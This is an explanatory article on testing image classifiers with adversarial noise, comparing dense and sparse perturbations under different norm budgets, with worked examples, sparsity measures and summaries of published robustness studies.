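# Testing image classifiers with adversarial noise: small changes to many pixels and large changes to few

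## What it means to test a classifier with noise

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "3". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many numbers that are adjusted during training on labelled pictures. A good classifier should return the same label when a picture changes in a way that does not matter, such as when a camera sensor adds a little grain. To test this with adversarial noise, the tester searches for the change, within some limit on its size, that is most likely to alter the label, rather than adding grain at random.

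A tester can limit the noise in two ways. Dense perturbations can change every pixel, but each only by a tiny amount, while sparse perturbations can change only a handful of pixels, but by as much as the full range from black to white.

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that networks with excellent test scores gave wrong labels after changes too small for people to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples, which gave the subject its name. They also found that one altered image would often fool several networks with different designs or different training data, so the fault was not confined to a single badly trained network. In the same year, security researchers working on spam and malware developed a similar method. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and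 colleagues (2017; the paper dates from 2013) got malicious PDF files past detectors by following the slope of the detector's score, and used handwritten digits to make the effect visible.

### Images, scores and gradients

To a program, a picture is an array of numbers. A greyscale pixel is one number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a colour pixel is three numbers. An 8-by-8 greyscale image of a digit has 64 numbers, while a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 32-by-32 colour images, has 3,072. Let x stand for the array and d for how many numbers it holds.

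From x the classifier computes one score for each class. Call the score of class k sₖ(x). The classifier's answer, f(x), is the class with the highest score:

f(x) = argmaxₖ sₖ(x)

The images at which two classes tie for the highest score form the decision boundary. Changing the answer means pushing x across it.

The gradient of a score lists, for each of the d numbers in the array, the rate at which the score changes when only that number changes. Suppose an image has only four pixels and the gradient of the score for "3" is (2, −1, 0, 0.5). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 then raises the score by about 0.02, raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01, and a small change to the third has almost no effect. For a small change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), the effects add up, so the score changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where the g's are the rates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014)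 pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the routine used to train the network, computes all these rates efficiently. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore find which pixels to change, and in which direction, to raise or lower the score.

### The invariant and its premise

The array of changes δ is the perturbation, and the collection S of all the changes a tester allows is the perturbation set. The property under test is an invariant:

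f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in S

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to very small changes. Digital images often store each number in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a change smaller than that would be lost in storage anyway. But testers routinely use larger changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel move by 0.25, a quarter of the range. They justified this by noting that the digits are almost entirely ink or no ink and that people still read the altered ones without difficulty. This second argument depends on what people can read rather than on what the file format can store.

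So the invariant has a premise, and the premise concerns people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, wrote it out with the help of a labelling oracle O. The oracle is a function that assigns every possible array its correct label, or a "garbage" label if the array shows nothing a person could name. In practice it stands for the agreed judgment of human labellers. The premise is that

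O(x + δ) = O(x) for every δ in S

A test should not require a classifier to keep the same answer when noise changes the correct label. For example, if noise really does turn a 3 into a 5, the classifier's answer should change.

When we start from an image that the classifier labels correctly, the classifier and the oracle can come to disagree in two ways.

| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
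|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer stays the same | no failure | invariance failure |
| Classifier's answer changes | sensitivity failure | no failure, if it changes to the new correct answer |

A sensitivity failure is the familiar adversarial example: the picture is still a 3 and the classifier now answers 5. In an invariance failure the picture has become a 5 and the classifier still answers 3. (Tramèr and colleagues leave out of this second kind any image that has merely turned to garbage; the new picture must have a definite label of its own.)

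A test of the invariant can detect only sensitivity failures. Invariance failures pass because the classifier's answer does not change. A program that answered "3" to every image would satisfy the invariant for any perturbation set, so a robustness figure means little without an accuracy figure. If the premise holds throughout S, invariance failures cannot occur inside S. However, the premise does not always hold, since people label some images differently after perturbations within commonly used budgets.

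Tramèr and colleagues showed that it is hard in general to choose an S that contains only harmless changes. Suppose a measure of distance placed every image closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. Then one could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example and copying its label. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself. Testers use simple arithmetic measures of size instead. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls formalising adversarial examples an ill-posed problem, because what people can perceive is partly subjective, and describes the usual measures as proxies for what people perceive.

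### Four ways to measure a change

Four such measures are in wide use, all written with the letter ℓ.

- ℓ0 is the number of entries of δ that are not zero.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single absolute change.

The last three are norms, but ℓ0 strictly speaking is not, because doubling every change does not double the count. Papers mostly treat it as one anyway.

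One perturbation of the four-pixel image adds 0.1 to every pixel, while another adds 0.4 to only the first pixel.

| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two changes are the same size when measured by ℓ1. The concentrated change is twice as large by ℓ2, because squaring gives extra weight to big entries, and four times as large by ℓ∞. The spread-out change is larger by ℓ0.

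A test fixes one measure and a budget, the largest perturbation it allows under that measure. Together they determine the perturbation set. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows the first perturbation but not the second, an ℓ0 budget of 1 allows the second but not the first, and an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 allows both. Tests therefore usually limit dense perturbations with the ℓ∞ norm and sparse ones with the ℓ0 count. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on learning systems, likewise says that the choice of distance limit makes an attack on images dense or sparse.

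Two details affect the numbers. To remain a valid image, x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.8 cannot increase by 0.4. In a colour image, each pixel has three entries, so the number of changed entries can be up to three times the number of changed pixels.

### Random noise and the worst case

The obvious way to test the invariant is to draw random values of δ from the perturbation set S and check the answer for each. With enough draws, this gives a good estimate of the fraction of S that changes the answer. This average-case estimate is a poor guide to whether a harmful δ exists. If one perturbation in a billion changes the answer, a million random draws have about a one in a thousand chance of including such a perturbation.

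Adversarial noise tests a classifier's worst case. An image counts as a failure if even one δ in the allowed set S produces a wrong label, and the classifier's robust error is the share of images drawn from the usual test data that fail.

Random noise usually has to be much larger than worst-case noise to change a classifier's output, and the gap grows with the number of pixels. Suppose the decision boundary near x is flat and lies at ℓ2 distance r. Worst-case noise points straight at the boundary and needs length r to reach it. Random noise spreads its length over d coordinates, so typically only about 1/√d of that length points toward the boundary, and the noise needs a length of about r√d to cross. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that this holds with high probability, up to constants, for flat boundaries and for curved ones whose curvature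 is small enough. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that, in one linear example with d = 2,500, the classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times larger than the adversarial noise that defeats it.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between random and worst-case noise, in which the tester chooses the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The length needed to change the classifier's label falls to about r√(d/m), where r is the worst-case length and d is the number of dimensions in the full input space. If m is one hundredth of d, this is ten times the worst-case length, which may still be too small to notice in a detailed picture.

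Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap in training. One of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4 percent of images carrying adversarial noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. They then trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The error on adversarial images was 86.2 percent when the noise moved each pixel up or down by the full amount, and 90.4 percent when each pixel's change was drawn evenly from the whole range. Training on adversarial noise reduced the error to 17.9 percent. The researchers explain that random noise that averages zero also moves the sum of rates times changes by zero on average. Its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so it rarely gives the network a hard example to learn from.

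The worst case is not the right test for every purpose. Fawzi and colleagues remarked that worst-case noise is very specific and that finding it requires full knowledge of the classifier, which may be a lot to assume. Someone concerned only with sensor grain has good reason to care about the average case. The worst case matters when an opponent chooses the noise, or when the tester wants to know what the classifier's answer depends on as well as how often it stays the same under noise.

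### What a search can establish, and what takes a proof

Finding the worst δ means solving an optimisation problem over thousands of variables. In practice, testers search for it by following the gradient or some substitute. If the search finds a δ that causes an error, anyone can confirm the result by running the classifier on x + δ. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no such δ exists for that image, because the search may have missed it.

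Biggio and colleagues' method changes an input step by step to lower the detector's score, while keeping the input within a maximum distance of the original. They warned that this descent can stop in a flat region before the input crosses the decision boundary, so they added a term that draws the search towards known legitimate samples. The term makes crossing more likely but changes the input more. If the search finds no adversarial input, the classifier may be robust, or the search may simply have followed a poor path.

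A certificate is a proof that no δ in S changes the classifier's answer on a given image. Szegedy and colleagues had already described the simplest form of this idea. If the top score's lead over each other score changes by at most K per unit of distance, and its lead over the runner-up at x is m, then no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the answer. A small K therefore guarantees that there are no adversarial examples nearby, but a large K is inconclusive because the bound may be loose.

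A search gives a lower bound on the number of vulnerable images, and a prover gives an upper bound. Suppose that, out of 100 correctly classified images, a search breaks 40, for an attack success rate of 40 percent, and a prover certifies 35. Then between 40 and 65 images are vulnerable, and 25 are undecided. Reporting the 40 alone as the classifier's vulnerability would be a mistake. Even a certificate proves only that f's answer stays the same, and the premise about the oracle remains an assumption.

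### The same idea in software engineering

Ordinary software tests compare a program's output with a known correct one. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons why this works badly for image classifiers. The possible inputs are endless, correct outputs are often unknown or expensive to get, and a single wrong label does not prove there is a bug, because classifiers are not expected to be perfectly accurate.

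Metamorphic testing checks a program without requiring the tester to know the correct output for each input. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in a 1998 technical report, now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs it again and checks a relation between the two outputs. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the example of a sine function, where a tester can check that sin(x) equals sin(π − x) without knowing the correct value of either. Terragni (2026) writes a metamorphic relation as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ in *From Untestable to Testable*, meaning that if the inputs satisfy relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy relation Rₒ. A tester can use one relation to check any number of automatically generated inputs without labels.

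The noise invariant fits this form. The inputs are x and x + δ, with δ in S, and the outputs must be equal. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) treats perturbations the same way, as "expected invariances under small, label-preserving transformations". It applies perturbations such as blur, brightness and zoom, each at a few levels of severity, and the score for a combination is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly. Because this score uses the stored labels, an image the model misclassified from the start can count against it even when the perturbation leaves the output unchanged and so satisfies the invariant. The framework excludes gradient-based attacks because they have no meaningful severity levels. The paper also distinguishes its scores from formal verification, which checks every perturbation within a norm budget around one image.

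Some violations are more trustworthy than others. Dwarakanath and colleagues derived some of their relations from the algorithm itself. They proved that if one reorders the pixels of all training and test images in the same way and retrains a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, its scores must stay the same. When such a relation fails, the code has a bug. Across two applications, their relations caught 71 percent of the bugs they had planted. The noise relation has no such proof and rests on the premise about human labels. In language tasks, where rewording a sentence can easily change its meaning, Terragni's group checked 937 violations by hand and judged only about 62 percent to be real faults. Altering a picture is probably less likely to change what it means, but automatic checks of the premise are unreliable for pictures too. Arif and colleagues tried a standard measure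 of image realism as a filter and found pairs of altered images with equal scores in which one image was still identifiable and the other was not.

Test generators have mostly limited how much an image may change and assumed that its label stays the same. *FuzzInsight* (2026) notes that many earlier fuzzers, programs that find faults by mutating inputs in bulk, discard mutated images whose change exceeds a norm limit. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) is unusual in allowing both kinds of noise. If the share of changed pixels is below a constant α, those pixels may change by any amount. Otherwise, every change must stay below a fraction β of the pixel range. The rule assumes that people would keep the same label in both cases.

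## How the same amount of change can be spread over many pixels or few

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels with three color channels each, or 3,072 entries. A perturbation can change every entry by 8/255, a common limit for dense noise. It can also change a single pixel by the full range in all three channels, for example from black to white. Many perturbations lie between these extremes, such as one that changes all three channels of 100 pixels by 0.1.

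| | Every entry by 8/255 | 100 pixels by 0.1 | One pixel by the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | 1,024 | 100 | 1 |
| ℓ0 (changed entries) | 3,072 | 300 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 30 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.1 | 1 |

The three ℓ2 norms agree to within half a percent, so you can't tell from the ℓ2 norm alone whether the noise is a faint haze over the whole picture or one white dot. The haze has an ℓ1 norm about 32 times the dot's and an ℓ∞ norm about 1/32 of the dot's.

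If k entries each change by an amount a, the ℓ2 norm is a√k. Raising the number of changed entries from 3 to 3,072 multiplies √k by 32, and reducing each change from 1 to 8/255 divides a by almost exactly 32, so the norm barely changes. The two norms nearly match only because of the picture's size. ImageNet, a large research collection of photographs, is usually tested at 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a change of 8/255 to every entry has an ℓ2 norm of about 12, while the single white dot still has a norm of 1.73. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) argues for testing with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ instead of ℓ1 and ℓ2, because ℓ1 and ℓ2 both mix the two strategies and vary strongly with image size.

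The budgets used in practice for different norms allow different amounts of change when measured by the same norm. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, list the usual values for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2, 24 for ℓ1 and 360 for ℓ0. If 360 entries all change by the full range, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 19. That is about 11 times the largest ℓ2 norm possible within the ℓ∞ budget and 38 times the ℓ2 budget. A classifier that does better under one of these budgets than under another has therefore not necessarily withstood more noise.

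### The shapes of the sets

The sets are easiest to picture for an image with two greyscale pixels, both mid-grey. On a plot with the change to one pixel on the horizontal axis and the change to the other on the vertical axis, an ℓ∞ budget allows a square, an ℓ2 budget a disc, and an ℓ1 budget a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. An ℓ0 budget of one pixel allows a cross that runs along both axes and ends where the pixels reach black or white.

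The square, the disc and the diamond are convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. The cross is not convex. Changing only the left pixel by 0.4 or only the right pixel by 0.4 is allowed, but the average of these two changes alters both pixels by 0.2, which the budget does not allow.

For a perturbation with 3,072 entries, the ℓ∞ set is a 3,072-dimensional box. Each entry can change up to its own limit, regardless of how much the others change. If a search produces a perturbation outside the box, the tester can bring it back by separately clipping each entry that exceeds its limit.

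The ℓ0 set is a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of which pixels may change. With a budget of ten pixels, each piece is a 30-dimensional box inside the 3,072-dimensional space, because each chosen pixel has three colour values that can vary over their full range. Choosing ten pixels out of 1,024 gives about 3.3 × 10²³ pieces. Even if each chosen pixel could take only the eight extreme colours, with every channel fully on or fully off, each piece would hold about a billion candidate images.

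All the pieces meet at the unaltered image. A search can move smoothly within one piece, but once the pixel budget is full, it can swap one changed pixel for another only by restoring the old pixel first or by jumping. The jump can be large, because a single allowed pixel change can have a squared ℓ2 length as large as the number of channels, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) notes. For a colour image, that gives a length of √3, or about 1.73, as with the white dot. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) blame this discrete structure for the poor results of a standard gradient search under ℓ0, although the same search measures robustness well under ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

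ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets admit both kinds of noise. The usual ℓ1 budget of 24 is enough to move eight pixels across the full range in every channel, or to move all 3,072 entries by about 2/255. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.29 to all three channels of one pixel, or about 2.3/255 everywhere.

Researchers often treat ℓ1 noise as sparse, which is only partly justified. Zhong and colleagues describe the ℓ1 set as the tightest convex set around the ℓ0 set, but warn that perturbations within an ℓ1 budget need not be sparse. They point to an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, which finds spread-out perturbations that SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 attack, misses. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) keep the ℓ1 budget and test the effect of also capping each individual change.

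### Counting pixels and counting channels

Published ℓ0 budgets are easy to misread because some count pixels and others count entries, the individual colour values within pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses the same rule in its distance for colour images. Other papers count entries, which they often call features. *σ-zero* (2024), for example, compares attacks on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 24, 50 and 100 features. A budget of 24 features could allow changes to eight pixels in every channel or to 24 pixels in one channel each. Zhong and colleagues list a usual budget of 360, which is also a count of entries. They explain in a footnote that this equals 120 pixels, and elsewhere in the same paper they write the budget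 as 120.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) ran four attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network, each designed to fool it with as few changes as possible. All four succeeded on every image.

| Attack | Changed pixels | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ0 | 7 | 21 |
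| GSA-SCAD | 15 | 21 |
| ATOS, minimising entries | 10 | 14 |
| ATOS, minimising pixels | 6 | 18 |

PGD-ℓ0 and GSA-SCAD change the same number of entries (single channel values), but one changes twice as many pixels as the other. Heshmati and colleagues' own method, ATOS, has two versions, and each does better than the other on the count it was designed to minimise. The team prefers to count pixels, because a viewer sees a pixel as altered whichever of its channels changed. That is a good reason when visibility is the concern, but the network receives 3,072 separate numbers, so counting entries is just as defensible in a study of what its output depends on.

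Croce and colleagues call limits on pixels and limits on entries "not directly comparable". They attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on perturbed images found by attacking the classifier as it learns. With a budget of 24 pixels, the robust error was 81.0 percent for a classifier trained against ℓ1 noise and 85.7 percent for one trained against ℓ2 noise. With a budget of 24 entries, the same attack gave 38.3 and 63.4 percent. The two classifiers were almost equally weak under the pixel limit, but the one trained against ℓ1 noise was much more robust under the entry limit. Whether the budget counted pixels or entries mattered much less for two ordinary ImageNet classifiers. With a budget of 50, their robust errors were 98.2 and 95.8 percent by pixels and 92.8 and 88.8 percent by entries.

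A colour pixel has three entries, so the true worst-case error at 24 pixels must lie between the errors at 24 and 72 entries. Judging by the CIFAR-10 figures, that range can be wide.

### Measuring how concentrated a perturbation is

The ℓ0 count has a second weakness, whichever unit is counted: it gives a tiny change the same weight as a huge one. Adding 0.0001 to each of the other 3,069 entries in the white dot example would make no visible difference, but it would raise the count from 3 to 3,072. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider the plain count unsuited to most practical work, and completely inappropriate when there is noise. The problem arises in real attacks because numerical searches leave many entries close to zero but not exactly zero. Heshmati and colleagues remove these small values by rounding their finished perturbations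 to whole 8-bit levels.

Effective support is a steadier alternative. It is the squared ℓ1 norm divided by the squared ℓ2 norm:

s(δ) = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

If k entries change by the same amount a and the rest stay still, the effective support is (ka)² / (ka²) = k, the same as the ℓ0 count. If the changes are unequal, the smaller ones count for less. The perturbation (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0) changes three entries, but its effective support is 0.36/0.18 = 2. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) proposed this measure for a different problem, reconstructing a signal from few measurements, and showed that it lies between 1 and the number of entries. It never exceeds the ℓ0 count, and equals it only when all the non-zero entries have the same size. For the white dot with 0.0001 added everywhere else, the effective support rises only from 3 to about 3.6.

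The Hoyer measure puts the same ratio on a scale from 0 to 1. For N entries it is

Hoyer(δ) = (√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1)

The Hoyer measure is 0 when every entry changes by the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry changes. For images of a fixed size, it adds no information beyond the effective support, because it depends on δ only through ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the effective support.

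The Gini index comes from the study of unequal incomes. Sort the absolute changes from smallest to largest, c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ c_N, and compute

Gini(δ) = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ/‖δ‖₁) · (N − k + ½)/N

Here too, 0 means perfectly even. For k equal changes among N entries, the formula reduces to 1 − k/N.

| | Every entry by 8/255 | 100 pixels by 0.1 | One pixel by the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective support | 3,072 | 300 | 3 |
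| Hoyer measure | 0 | 0.70 | 0.987 |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The measures agree at the extremes and differ in between. The 100-pixel perturbation scores close to the sparse end on the Gini index but noticeably further from it on the Hoyer measure. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six properties that a measure of sparsity ought to have. For example, moving some of a large change to a smaller one should lower the score, and multiplying every change by the same factor should leave it unchanged. Only the Gini index met all six. The Hoyer measure failed the one requiring that the score stay the same when a copy of the whole list is appended to it, which hardly matters when every image has the same number of entries.

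The effective support, Hoyer measure and Gini index do not depend on where the changes are. Shuffling the entries of a perturbation leaves all three unchanged, so 300 changed entries in one solid patch score the same as the same 300 values scattered across the image. Describing the arrangement requires a separate measure.

### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured both how concentrated the changes to an image were and how they were arranged. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are the cases p = 1 and p = 2 of the ℓp norm, which is calculated by raising each absolute change to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. Because p need not be a whole number, they attacked classifiers at values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, and also at 1.01. They tested nine architectures: five convolutional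 networks, which combine neighbouring pixels through small filters, and four transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The four datasets were CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of German traffic signs.

A budget of 1 means something different for each p, so for every combination of classifier, dataset and p, the researchers chose the budget that cut the classifier's accuracy to a third of its normal value. A classifier that normally scored 90 percent would fall to 30 percent under every norm. This comparison is fairer than one at equal ℓ2 length, because it holds the damage constant while the form of the noise varies.

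They measured sparsity with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, and smoothness with three measures of their own. Two of these quantify how much a perturbation changes after blurring or after removing its fine detail, since a smooth pattern changes little. The third quantifies how well each pixel's value can be predicted from the values and slopes around it. They rescaled every measure from 0 to 1, then looked for the p that maximized the lowest of the five scores.

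The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity generally fell at values of p between 1.3 and 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers varied more and were often 1.4 to 1.5. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off near 1.4, and sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8.

Both sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3 instead of rising steadily as p approached 1. Eilers and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change of algorithm, because the method they used for larger p does not work at exactly 1. The paper is inconsistent about which method gives sparser noise where one replaces the other, but its count of non-zero pixels shows that the p = 1 method changes more pixels on most classifiers. The dip at p = 1 is therefore weak evidence about the ℓ1 norm itself. The range of 1.3 to 1.5 also depends on the rescaling, which gives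 a measure that barely varies between p = 1 and p = 2 as much weight as one that varies greatly. This range describes the form of the noise, not how visible people would find it.

The researchers repeated the attacks on adversarially trained versions of the classifiers. In this training, three quarters of each batch consisted of perturbed images, with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. Attacks on these versions were less sparse. Even at values of p near 1, where one would expect the most concentrated noise, the attacks had to alter almost the whole image to reduce accuracy to a third. Eilers and colleagues conclude that the training is particularly effective against sparse noise. Part of the effect may come from how the budgets were matched. A more robust classifier needs a larger budget before its accuracy falls that far, and because no entry can go beyond black or white, a larger budget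 eventually has to be spread over more pixels.

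## Why many small changes and few large changes can both alter the answer

The simplest kind of score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image plus a constant b:

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b

The gradient of this score is the list of weights w at every image, so a perturbation δ changes the score by exactly w·δ, however large δ is. When a linear classifier has several classes, one class's lead over another is also a weighted sum, so we can calculate how much of that lead a perturbation can remove in the same way.

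### The largest change each budget allows

To raise the score under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the tester raises each entry with a positive weight by ε and lowers each entry with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so the total increase is ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|.

An ℓ0 limit of k lets the tester change at most k entries. If each entry can move by 1, the full range from black to white, then changing entry i moves the score by |wᵢ|. The tester therefore picks the k entries with the largest |wᵢ|, and the score moves by the sum of those k values.

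When the ℓ2 norm of the change is limited to ε, the tester can move the score most by changing each entry in proportion to its weight, which moves the score by ε times the Euclidean length of w. When the ℓ1 norm is limited to ε, a unit of change counts the same in every entry, so the tester can move the score most by changing only the entry with the largest |wᵢ|, which moves the score by ε times that value.

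For all three true norms, if the budget limits the ℓp norm of δ to ε, the largest change is ε times the ℓq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the same rule holds approximately for neural networks when ε is small, with the gradient in place of w. The rule does not cover the ℓ0 count, which is not a norm.

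The ℓ0 result changes when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. An entry xᵢ can then move in the direction that raises the score by at most cᵢ, which is 1 − xᵢ if its weight wᵢ is positive and xᵢ if its weight is negative. The tester's best choice is the k entries with the largest products |wᵢ|cᵢ. A pixel that is already white can't be used to raise the score if its weight is positive, however large that weight is, because its value can't increase.

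Without these limits, changing a single entry with a non-zero weight could move a linear score by any amount. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the limits for a neural network on MNIST. Their attack needed to change a median of 13 pixels to alter the answer when changed pixels had to stay within the normal range, but only one when pixels could take values up to 100 times beyond that range.

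The range also matters for ℓ1 budgets, because using the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 24 on one entry would require a change 24 times the full range. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that established ℓ1 attacks were weaker than they could be because they did not account for the limits on image values. If every entry has room to move by 1, the best use of an ℓ1 budget of 24 is to move the 24 most heavily weighted entries by the full range, which is also the best use of an ℓ0 budget of 24 entries.

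### Two examples with 3,072 weights

Suppose one linear score for a CIFAR-10 image gives all 3,072 entries weights of size 0.01, while another gives ten entries weights of size 1 and the rest zero. Suppose also that every entry can change as much as needed without leaving its valid range.

| Budget | All weights 0.01 | Ten weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.58 |
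| ℓ0, 1 entry | 0.01 | 1 |
| ℓ0, 24 entries | 0.24 | 10 |
| ℓ1, 24, within the pixel range | 0.24 | 10 |

If the weights are spread evenly, fully changing about 96 entries moves the score as far as changing every entry by 8/255. If ten entries have large weights, fully changing one of them moves the score three times as far as changing every entry by 8/255.

Now suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 for both classifiers. The classifier with even weights fails the dense test, which moves its score by 0.96, but it stays correct when ten entries change, because they move its score by only 0.1. The classifier with ten large weights passes the dense test but fails when a single entry changes. One test can't replace the other, because the dense test depends on the sum of all the weights and the sparse test depends on the few largest.

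Sparse noise is least effective relative to dense noise when all the weights are equal in size, because the k largest weights always have an average size at least as high as the average over all 3,072. So changing 97 entries is enough to match a dense change of 8/255 on any linear score, if each entry can move by the full range. The usual sparse budget is 360 entries, nearly four times as many.

### The linear explanation

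Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that linear behaviour is enough to explain adversarial examples. Some researchers had earlier suspected that deep networks were too non-linear or had overfitted their training data. If a linear model has n weights, one per pixel, with an average absolute value of m, then changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn. This effect grows with the number of pixels, so the score can change a lot even when ε is too small to notice.

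They demonstrated this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Their model separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6 percent. Moving every pixel up or down by 0.25, depending on the sign of its weight, raised the error to 99 percent. The derivation above is exact for this model, so no other change within the limit could raise the error further. A person looking at the pattern of signs would not connect it with 3s and 7s.

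Neural networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each side of zero. If networks behave linearly enough, a single step along the signs of the gradient should fool them. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, one step of size 0.1 raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87 percent, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 percent.

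That is good evidence that the gradient at the original image remains informative when many pixels change slightly, but it isn't evidence about sparse noise, which changes each chosen pixel much more.

### Larger images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected one part of this account. Under the εmn formula, vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the typical weight stays the same size. In practice, a unit with more inputs starts training with smaller weights, which keeps the size of its output stable. For a unit with d inputs, the typical starting weight is proportional to 1/√d, so the sum of the weights' absolute values grows as √d. Enlarging an image from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 multiplies d by 64 but should multiply the effect of a dense change by only 8.

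They proved that this √d growth holds for a wide class of ReLU networks with random weights, as at the start of training, almost regardless of architecture. The proof does not cover trained networks, so they tested those by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side, copying neighbouring pixels, and training separate networks at each size. The sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on size. Stronger adversarial training weakened the growth and eventually removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point.

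Copying pixels adds no information, so it did not make the pictures themselves harder to classify. A network could have averaged the copies and been no more vulnerable than before. The extra vulnerability in this experiment must therefore come from how the networks use their inputs.

Comparing norms across image sizes also requires a rule for the budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

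which keeps the typical change per entry the same. Matched in this way to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets for a CIFAR-10 image would be about three and a half and four times their usual values. With the rule in place, the predicted effect grows as √d under every ℓp norm.

The rule has no version for ℓ0, and it fits ℓ1 poorly because it assumes that the change is spread over all the entries, whereas the best ℓ1 change to a linear score is concentrated. For sparse noise, if a typical weight shrinks as 1/√d, changing a fixed number of entries has less effect in a larger image, but changing a fixed share of them has more.

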